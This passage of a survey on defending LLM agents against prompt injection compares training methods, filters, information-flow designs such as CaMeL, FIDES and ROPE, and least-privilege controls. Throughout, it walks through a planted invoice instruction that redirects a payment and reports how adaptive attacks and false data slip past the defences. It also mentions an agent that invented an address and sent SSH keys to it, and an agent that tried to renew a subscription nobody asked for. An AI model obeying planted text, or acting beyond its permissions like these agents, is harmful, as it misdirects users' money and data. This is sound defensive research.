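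Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with attacks meant to make the model print a fixed phrase. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ. Automated attacks were more effective. When another LLM composed the injected text, StruQ reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Attacks that used the model's gradients to search for effective text still worked more than half the time on both. The models' general usefulness hardly changed, though the tests covered single exchanges without tools.

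### SecAlign: learning from the wrong answer too

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that this isn't enough, because a language model can produce so many different outputs that making one more likely does little to suppress the one an attacker wants. SecAlign therefore shows the model both the right answer and the attacker's, and trains it to prefer the right one.

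Each training example has three parts. The input, $x$, contains a real instruction and some data with a second instruction inserted. The desirable response, $y_w$, answers the real instruction, and the undesirable response, $y_l$, answers the inserted one. If the invoice case were a training example, the agent would pay the supplier in $y_w$ and the attacker in $y_l$. The actual examples used general tasks from a public dataset. The inserted instruction came from another task in the same dataset and already had an answer, so nobody had to write or label anything by hand.

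The model then learns by minimising this quantity, known as the direct preference optimisation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The difference between their logarithms, $\Delta(y)$, measures how much more or less likely training has made a response. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the team set at 0.1, controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as $\Delta$ for the desirable response rises relative to $\Delta$ for the undesirable one.

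The two copies are identical at the start, so $\Delta$ is 0 for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the desirable response unchanged and lowers the log-probability of the undesirable response by 50. The input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and the loss drops to about 0.007. A change of that size is realistic for whole sentences. In experiments on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the undesirable response fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign.

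Chen and colleagues ran their own security tests, also in 2024 and again on single exchanges. Handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign models. The strongest automated attack, which searched for weaknesses in the defended model itself, succeeded 8% of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct and 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct with SecAlign, compared with 45% and 27% with StruQ, and 97% and 89% with no defence. The researchers also tried one type of fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained with the instruction hierarchy. The attack succeeded 1% of the time, but the models are too different for a fair comparison of the instruction hierarchy with SecAlign.

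### What happened when the training reached agents

SecAlign can severely reduce an agent's usefulness, as several of its inventors reported in *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). They applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and tested the resulting model on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent's utility without an attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, so the perfect security score meant little.

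They traced much of the problem to the position of the inserted instructions, which had always come at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, whatever its source, but in an agent that instruction is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, the model returned an empty answer. The invoice assistant might have failed in the same way before opening the attachment.

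Meta-SecAlign changes the training in two ways. It puts about half the inserted instructions at the beginning of the data, so that the model has to rely on the label that marks the data channel. It also uses the original model, instead of a much older one, to generate the examples of right and wrong answers, so that training focuses less on changing the model's style. The resulting model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

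That rise in utility is specific to this Llama model, which tended to get stuck in loops until the training happened to fix the problem. The results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, are a better guide to what to expect. Its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while its utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

Chen and colleagues also measured several commercial models. The table gives attack success rates, all for fixed attacks. InjecAgent tests a single response to a tool result that contains planted text, and WASP tests agents that browse the web. SEP is the dataset from Zverev and colleagues that inserts unrelated instructions into data.

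| Model | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | WASP (attack completed) | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 14.7% | 53.8% | 2.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 22.7% | 2.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 74.6% |

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on the agent tests is good evidence for this view. OpenAI improved something, and every application that moved to the newer model benefited. Training may not account for all of the improvement, because developers may also run their own filters behind the service, and outside testers can't separate the two. The measurements come from a research group, not the developers, but they don't cover later models or attacks that adapt. Chen and colleagues say developers are now working on adaptive attacks, citing Anthropic's July 2026 announcement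 of Claude Opus 5.

The SEP column supports the case less well, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the inserted instruction more than half the time. This may be because SEP's instructions are harmless. A model might have learned to refuse suspicious instructions without learning to ignore every instruction that appears in data. It would then refuse the planted payment but might still obey a planted request that looked innocent, such as one to send a copy of the receipt to another address.

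### Filters

A filter doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a company can put one in front of a commercial model it can't retrain. Some filters only classify text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, is a small model that returns the probability that a text contains an injection. According to *PISmith*, PIGuard is similar but has extra measures to reduce "over-defense", meaning alarms about harmless text. If either flagged the invoice, the harness could withhold it from the assistant, and someone would have to deal with the bill by hand.

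Other filters try to remove the planted text and keep the rest. PromptArmor uses a carefully written prompt to have an ordinary LLM check the data for injected instructions and copy out any it finds. Software then deletes the matching text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. Shi and colleagues reported that none of their four fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded when PromptArmor used GPT-4.1. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the combined attack success rate was 6.8%.

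DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to take the user's request and the outside text and return a cleaned copy of the text. It was trained on about 19,000 ordinary examples, each in its original form and with three kinds of simulated attack, usually inserted at random positions. The filter learned to copy harmless text unchanged and leave out the inserted instructions.

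The filter needs the user's request because plenty of harmless text is phrased as an instruction. A version of DataFilter trained without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but it did so by deleting every sentence that looked like a command. On an invoice, that could include the line naming the account to pay. If the filter also receives the user's request to pay the supplier, it has some basis for keeping that line and removing the planted instruction.

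Wang and colleagues compared these defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The second column gives the highest success rate among four fixed attacks.

| Defence | Highest attack success rate | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| Delimiters | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21.8% | 82.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% |
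| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 evidently learned to recognise a style of writing rather than instructions that don't belong. On InjecAgent, it reduced the success rate of attacks with conspicuous override wording from 38.6% to 0.1%, but only reduced the rate for attacks without such wording from 34.4% to 33.8%.

The comparison between PromptArmor and DataFilter needs some caution. Shi and colleagues had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt PromptArmor and reworded its prompt. Each team found that its own filter had the lowest attack success rate. Much of the open evidence for this approach also comes from one group of researchers, since Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of Berkeley co-wrote the papers on StruQ, SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and DataFilter. They have been candid about their methods' failures, but more tests by people with no method of their own to promote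 would help.

Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter, one of the better filters, adds only 3.7% to the cost and 4.0% to the running time of an agent based on GPT-5.1.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the text counts as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends heavily on the base rate, the share of documents that contain an attack.

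Suppose an assistant reads a million documents and one in 10,000, or 100 in total, contains an attack. This rate is an assumption, but planted instructions must be rare in ordinary business mail. Suppose also that a filter catches 70% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless documents at a high threshold, and catches 95% and flags 2% at a low one. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks from 30 to 5 but increases false alarms from about 1,000 to about 20,000, which is about 760 more false alarms for each additional attack caught.

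Some filters can't be adjusted much by changing their threshold. Wang and colleagues set Prompt Guard's threshold at 0.5 and report that its scores tend to fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so moving the threshold a little would probably change few decisions. A developer who wanted a different balance between missed attacks and false alarms would need a different filter.

Shi and colleagues measured error rates for several filters on AgentDojo's tool results. The table applies their rates to the same million documents. DataSentinel and the DeBERTa-based detector are earlier filters they tested for comparison.

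| Filter | Harmless text flagged | Attacks missed | False alarms | Attacks caught (of 100) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 0.10% | 48.78% | about 1,000 | 51 | 4.9% |
| DeBERTa-based detector | 28.41% | 22.03% | about 284,000 | 78 | 0.03% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.24% | 15.74% | about 112,000 | 84 | 0.07% |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | about 5,600 | nearly all | 1.8% |
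| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | about 700 | nearly all | 12% |

Even with the best of these filters, seven out of eight alarms would be false. A person reviewing the alarms would soon learn to dismiss them. If attacks were more common, with one in every 100 documents containing one, about 93% of the alarms from PromptArmor with GPT-4o would be real. Predicting how a filter will perform in a particular company therefore requires an estimate of how often that company is attacked, as well as the filter's test results.

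The chance of a false alarm also grows with each tool result an agent reads. If an agent reads 20 results and the filter wrongly flags 0.56% of harmless ones, independently each time, about one task in ten will have a false alarm. With the DeBERTa-based detector, nearly every task would have one. The effect depends on how the system responds to the alarm. Blocking the invoice delays a payment, while deleting a line may leave the assistant without the account number.

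### When the screening model is also a target

The main objection to these defences is that they are vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the model they protect. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes prompt-level defences as easy to defeat because they still depend on a language model, which an attacker can also target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can target DataFilter directly. The text planted in the invoice would have to get past two models, but both read it and neither is guaranteed to resist it.

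Defenders of filters reply that detecting an injection is easier than resisting one in the middle of a task. The results from Shi and colleagues support this. GPT-4.1 followed planted instructions in about 55% of cases when it was running the agent, but missed only 0.13% of them when it was acting as a guard. A guard only has to decide whether the text contains an injection, and it has no tools to misuse. If an attacker fools the guard, the planted text reaches the agent, as it would have without a filter. The main added harm is that people may have trusted the agent with more because they expected the filter to work.

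DataSentinel detects injections with a model deliberately made easy to hijack. It gives this model the outside text along with an instruction to repeat a secret code. If the model fails to repeat the code, something in the text has probably hijacked it. DataSentinel missed nearly half the attacks in Shi and colleagues' tests.

The other reply is that imperfect layers still reduce the number of incidents. If a filter lets through 10% of attacks and the model behind it would follow 5% of attacks on its own, one attack in 200 succeeds, assuming the two fail independently. That assumption is optimistic for two language models trained on similar text, because an attack that one misses is probably more likely than average to work on the other. Even so, the second layer stops some attacks unless it fails every time the first does.

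Wallace and colleagues compare such measures to the browser warnings and spam classifiers that protect people on the web. Spam filters are useful even though some spam gets through. The comparison holds best for an attacker who sends the same planted text to thousands of companies and moves on when it fails. It is weaker for one who keeps rewriting the text until it works, and an adaptive attack of that sort later succeeded against DataFilter in 83% of cases on AgentDojo. If an assistant can move money, a few such persistent attackers may matter more than thousands who move on after failing.

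## The case for separating trusted instructions from untrusted data by design

An attacker who can keep rewriting a planted text will probably find a version that the model follows. Some researchers therefore assume that untrusted text will fool the model, and they design the surrounding system so that the text still can't choose a consequential action. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they would give up some of the agent's generality to get them.

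Part of the case for separation by design is that a high detection rate is not enough evidence of security. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, regards a filter that catches 99% of attacks as a failure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Nobody would accept a defence against SQL injection with that failure rate. A measured success rate also covers only the attacks that were tested, whereas a rule that does not take the planted text as input produces the same result however the attacker words it.

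### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the designer expects it to go wrong at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the two models.

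The privileged model never receives the untrusted text or anything the quarantined model writes about it. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. It then requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. The privileged model then has the controller show $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only a model that can't act on it. Willison makes an exception for answers that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories, which the privileged model may receive.

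Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

The design also has a flaw that its proposer had not noticed. As with any fixed plan, an attacker can't add a step but can still change the values the plan uses. If text planted in an invoice causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the controller follows the plan exactly and sends the attacker the money. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem with confidential data in a formal model of such an agent. A quarantined model that sees both a malicious email and the user's private notes can copy the notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

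### CaMeL

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to fix this flaw with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". The paper's lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, was also the lead author of AgentDojo.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, using only the user's request. The program can call tools, as well as a quarantined model that extracts values in a set format, such as email addresses, from untrusted text. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, explains that the interpreter attaches records to every value of its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). These records are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. A value computed from other values inherits their history.

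Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function. The function receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny". No language model takes part in that decision. If the policy doesn't allow a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the invoice that Acme Supplies emailed me today." The privileged model might write this program:

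```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Acme Supplies")
invoice = read_attachment(email)
bill    = query_quarantined_llm("Find the amount and account number", invoice)
send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

By the time the interpreter reaches the last line, it holds these labels:

| Value | Source | Readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme Supplies" | The user's request | The user | Yes |
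| `invoice` | An email from outside | The user and the supplier | No |
| `bill.account` | The quarantined model, reading `invoice` | The user and the supplier | No |
| `bill.amount` | The quarantined model, reading `invoice` | The user and the supplier | No |

If the planted text contains an instruction to make a second payment, it has no effect, because no line of the program makes one. If the text causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the program tries to pay the attacker. But if the policy allows payments only to accounts from the user or the user's saved list of suppliers, the interpreter stops and asks the user, because `bill.account` came from the invoice.

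It would also stop if the account number were genuine, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is right. A better program would look up Acme's account in the saved list and take only the amount from the invoice. The payment could then go through without a question if the policy accepted an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit. The attacker could still inflate the bill within that limit, but the money would go to Acme.

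Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the threat model. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to multi-agent systems, the loss of utility should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems reasonable for tasks a model can plan in advance, but it is less clear for tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

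### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program it runs, because the program comes from the user's request alone. It also guarantees that no value reaches a tool if the value's recorded sources and readers violate that tool's policy.

Other researchers have since tried to state and prove this precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL in a small programming language and relies on a property called noninterference, which means that changes to data labelled untrusted can't affect any value the system treats as trusted. In its example, an agent sends a message to an address it finds in an email that contains an injection. The injection can't change the subject or body of the message. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can still reject it.

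*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* adds CaMeL-style labels to its leaking agent and gives a machine-checked proof that the private notes no longer get out. The proof holds however the quarantined model behaves, even if it obeys the attacker completely. This is the approach's main advantage over training and filters, whose protection depends on how a model responds.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

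- The user's request is trustworthy.
- The labels are correct when data enters the system.
- The policies forbid the actions that would do harm.
- Every consequential action passes through the interpreter, which has no bugs that matter.

CaMeL also protects only actions. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, and CaMeL's designers list such text-to-text attacks as outside their goals. They say that CaMeL does not fully solve prompt injection.

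### FIDES: labels that combine

A program written in advance is rigid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing earlier results. FIDES applies information-flow control, a technique that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces back to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976.

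Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets this label:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the integrity labels, and $i_1 \sqcup i_2$ is U if either of them is U. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sets of readers, and $R_1 \cap R_2$ contains only the readers in both. Mixed data is therefore only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part, and only people who may read every part may read the mixture.

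In the invoice case, the invoice might have the label (U, {user, supplier}) and the user's bank statement the label (T, {user}). A note that draws on both would have the label (U, {user}). FIDES checks these labels against two policies. The first allows a consequential call only if the call and its arguments are trusted, so the note can't lead to a payment. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient may read that information, so the agent can't send the note to the supplier. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser version of the first policy, which requires only that the choice of tool be based on trusted data and so would let a false account number through.

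Nobody can reliably tell which part of a prompt influenced a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the prompt. One untrusted email would then make the whole conversation untrusted and block later actions. To avoid this, FIDES puts the untrusted parts of a tool result into variables, as in the dual-LLM pattern, but leaves the trusted parts visible to the model.

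When the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text, it can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no, which the planning model can see, and then extracts the details into a variable that stays hidden from the planning model. FIDES records the form of the answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. An attacker who controls the answer can cause an unwanted calendar entry but has only one bit for sending the planning model an instruction.

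Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that AgentDojo misjudged, attacks succeeded 152 times against the undefended agent and never against FIDES with its policies switched on. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could then open variables holding untrusted text and continue the task. No attacks succeeded against a stricter version that could never open those variables, even without policies, but it completed fewer tasks. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed about 84% of tasks on average across the four suites, and FIDES completed about 50%. The ordinary agent with the same kind of policy checks completed 42%.

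The perfect security score depends on how the team chose the labels. The team marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Many of the tasks that the agent could no longer complete under FIDES were ones that the policy is meant to block. AgentDojo's banking suite often asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is similar to paying an invoice. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES classifies the conversation as too untrusted to allow the agent to schedule a payment.

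### ROPE: checking where a value appears

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to recover such tasks. It points out that computer systems can already establish who wrote something, for example through authenticated email addresses and protected transaction records. An attacker can write "this is your supplier" in an email but can't normally send it from the supplier's authenticated address.

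ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors: the user's own request and identity (T1), content from an authenticated sender whom the user named (T2), and the user's own records, such as a log of past payments (T3). When a task starts, a language model called the router reads only the request and other trusted information. It chooses a rule for each sensitive parameter, such as the recipient of a payment. The agent works normally and reads everything, including any planted text.

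Before each call that would change something, ordinary code checks the sensitive values. Under a rule $m$ that names trust anchors, it accepts these values at step $t$:

$$\mathrm{Adm}_t(m) = \{v : v \text{ occurs whole in some } c \in C_t(a) \text{ with } a \in A(m)\}$$

$A(m)$ is the set of anchors the rule accepts, and $C_t(a)$ is the set of texts from anchor $a$ available so far. A value "occurs whole" if it isn't just a fragment of a longer name or number.

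For the invoice, the router might choose the rule that accepts the user's records. If the user has paid this supplier before, the genuine account number is in the payment log and passes the check, even though the agent read it in the attachment. The attacker's number isn't in the log, so ROPE blocks the payment. CaMeL would treat both numbers as untrusted, because it checks how the program obtained a value, not whether the value also appears somewhere trustworthy.

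A new supplier is harder to handle. A rule that trusts named senders would accept an account number in the body of an email from the supplier's authenticated address. But ROPE treats all of an unsigned file as untrusted, because anyone could have written any part of it, so if the number appears only in an unsigned invoice attached to the email, the user would have to supply it.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can't reach a parameter guarded in this way. The proof assumes that the platform truthfully identifies senders and records, that the records contain only values of trusted origin, and that the list of sensitive tools and parameters is complete. The agent may write to the records during a task, which could break the second assumption. They show that this assumption still holds if every value the agent writes there has passed a check at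 least as strict as the check on values later read from the records. They also prove that rewording the planted text can't change ROPE's decision about a given value.

Rewording can still change what the agent attempts. An injection might steer the agent to pay a different supplier who is also in the records, and ROPE would accept the account number. The check can also reject a correct value. If ROPE also guarded the amount, and the user wanted to pay two invoices in one transfer, the total might not appear in any accepted text.

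ROPE's designers compared it with rival defenses on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks make the agent change its plans as it learns more. With GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent completed 46.7% of tasks when it wasn't attacked, and attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time. With ROPE, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks, and attack success fell to 0.3%. With CaMeL, it completed no tasks.

The same tests showed that hiding data from the planning model can be dangerous. PFI, another defence that does this, had to send the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other systems) to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. The planning model had no access to the address, so it made one up and sent the keys there.

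### Simpler designs for narrower agents

Many agents do only a few kinds of work, so they don't need an interpreter or a system of labels. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that a designer can choose from or combine.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results | It can't respond to what it finds |
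| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email | It can't add a step later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Make the answer about their own document wrong | It can't reason freely across documents |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values by name only | Change those values | It can't look at the text it is working with |
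| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values in the program | It has to foresee the whole task |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first action | It loses the wording of the request |

The last pattern deals mainly with hostile users or with text that an honest user has pasted in, while the others deal with outside data. CaMeL is an example of the fifth pattern and adds labels and policies to control the values.

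Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included but gains nothing by it, because they could have done the same with a real invoice. This protection requires that the model sending the email attach the files without reading them.

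Even a team that never builds CaMeL can use this way of thinking to identify the worst outcome that planted text could cause in a particular application and decide whether that outcome is acceptable.

### Wrong labels and badly written policies

The proofs do not establish that the labels are correct. Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail here, and they found the assignment of labels "under-specified in every system we surveyed". A user may paste an attacker's text into a request, where it counts as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted. Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely.

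ROPE offers the best reply so far. It takes labels from the structure of the data and the platform's authentication, never from claims in the text. When trusted and untrusted material are mixed and software can't separate them, ROPE treats all of it as untrusted. But authentication identifies an account, not the person using it. If an attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the false account number arrives from the right address, and ROPE's first condition no longer protects the user.

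Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection classifier clears it. They rightly warn against relying on this too much. An attacker who fooled the classifier would also get past the policy, so the design would have the same weakness as an ordinary filter.

Users also have to write and maintain the policies, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles with the permission rules of Amazon's cloud service. An interpreter will enforce even a rule that allows payments to any account mentioned in an email. Rules that are too strict make the agent ask for approval so often that the user stops reading the requests.

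Willison hopes that well-chosen defaults and a clear interface will spare most users from writing rules. ROPE has a model choose the rules instead. In the tests, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the list of sensitive parameters and the default rules, and the researchers reviewed them. The model then adapted the rules to each task. An organisation can forbid the router to relax the defaults. This limits the harm from a misunderstood request, but it would also block some of the legitimate tasks that ROPE is meant to allow.

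Even a perfect policy-writer would have difficulty with requests such as "do what this email asks". The user has deliberately let outside text choose the action, so instructions can no longer be separated from untrusted data. Asking for a yes or no, as FIDES does, helps when the user has named the possible action in advance. Narisetty and colleagues call the general case the deepest open problem for these defences.

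### Leaks that the labels miss

Labels follow data from one value to another, but information can also leak through what the agent does. Suppose an agent sends a supplier a reminder only if the user's private accounts show an overdue delivery. The reminder may contain nothing confidential, but the supplier learns something about the accounts by receiving it. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, which is one kind of side channel, an unintended route by which information gets out.

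The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system and discusses a third, based on timing, which the implementation mitigates. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms that labels that follow data but ignore the program's choices are not enough for some plans. It also finds that an attacker who can see a blocked request, including its arguments, may learn the private data that the block was meant to protect. This leak disappears if the attacker can see only which tool the system refused.

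FIDES allows implicit flows to keep the agent usable. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers only direct flows of data. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking every implicit flow would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent had read something private. They add that web browsers and the Android tracking system TaintDroid make the same compromise. This is sensible when the alternative is an agent that can send out a whole mailbox, but harder to justify when the secret is a single fact, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis.

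### False data that contains no instruction

A defence that separates instructions from data may miss an attack that contains no instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study text disguised as trusted data, such as the name of a comment's author or the record of an earlier tool call. The agent continues the user's task but relies on information supplied by the attacker. In their tests, injected instructions succeeded against leading agent defences 0.0% to 0.7% of the time, whereas false data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. They also found the weakness in commercial coding and browsing agents, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged their reports.

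The 50% figure is a maximum across defences, so it isn't a failure rate for any particular design. It does show that separating instructions from data is not enough. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents also need to isolate trusted data from untrusted data, which field-by-field labels are designed to do. If an attacker types a false sender's name into the body of an email, the model may treat it as real, but ROPE's labelling software doesn't read the body and still attributes the text to the real sender. This is a good reason to expect the more detailed labelling schemes to do better, provided the policy checks the values that matter.

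Labels offer no protection where the policy allows untrusted values, as it must for many summaries and some amounts. A false invoice could lead the quarantined model to report that the supplier has changed banks. The agent would show this report to the user, who might then type the new account number into a fresh request. CaMeL would treat the number as trusted because it came from the user.

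## The case for limiting an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings

A payment limit still works after a false account number has got past every label. If the invoice assistant can pay out at most 500 euros a day, an attacker can steal no more than that, no matter who or what the false number fooled. More generally, the damage from a fooled agent depends on what the agent can access, and security engineers have been restricting what programs can access for decades.

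OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible with all controls in force. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that an injection that does little harm in a closely confined agent could leak data or alter systems in one with wide access to files and stored credentials. Both argue from principle and offer no measurements.

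The same limits apply when an agent goes wrong without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. An injection filter wouldn't catch this, because there is no planted text. A rule that allows payments only against approved invoices would stop the renewal.

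### Least privilege

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 statement of least privilege, that programs should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They added that a system should deny access unless somebody has granted it. The paper observes that coding agents commonly do the opposite, inheriting the user's files, credentials and network access as soon as the user installs them.

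*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels. The third column applies them to the invoice assistant.

| Level | What it restricts | For the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the agent has | No tool for opening accounts or taking out loans |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No payment until there is an invoice to pay |
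| Argument | The values the agent passes to the tool | Only certain payees and amounts |
| Data | How much the tool returns | The supplier's record, without the rest of the address book |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | The sub-agent that reads attachments can't pay |

Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need, so something outside the model has to restrict them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases.

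Users often try to do this with a list of forbidden commands. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 such lists that people had written for agents and published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists missed some of what they were meant to block, because an operating system usually offers many ways to do the same thing. Completing a list aimed at specific operations would take another 217 commands on average. This is good evidence for Saltzer and Schroeder's second principle, since a list of permitted actions does not require anyone to foresee all the harmful ones.

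Most of the support for least privilege comes from ordinary software. *Authorization Architectures* finds no agreed way to evaluate it for agents, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Progent: a rule for every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to individual tool calls. Each of their rules names a tool, either allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. In slightly simplified notation, a rule for the invoice might be:

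```
allow send_payment when { account == ACME_SAVED_ACCOUNT and amount <= 500 }
```

Before each tool call, ordinary software looks up the rules for that tool. It checks the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks the call if none matches. A payment to the attacker's account matches no rule, so it is blocked. The agent receives an error message and can continue the user's task. Narisetty and colleagues classify Progent and its relatives as reference monitors, a design from the 1970s in which a small, tamper-proof program checks every access.

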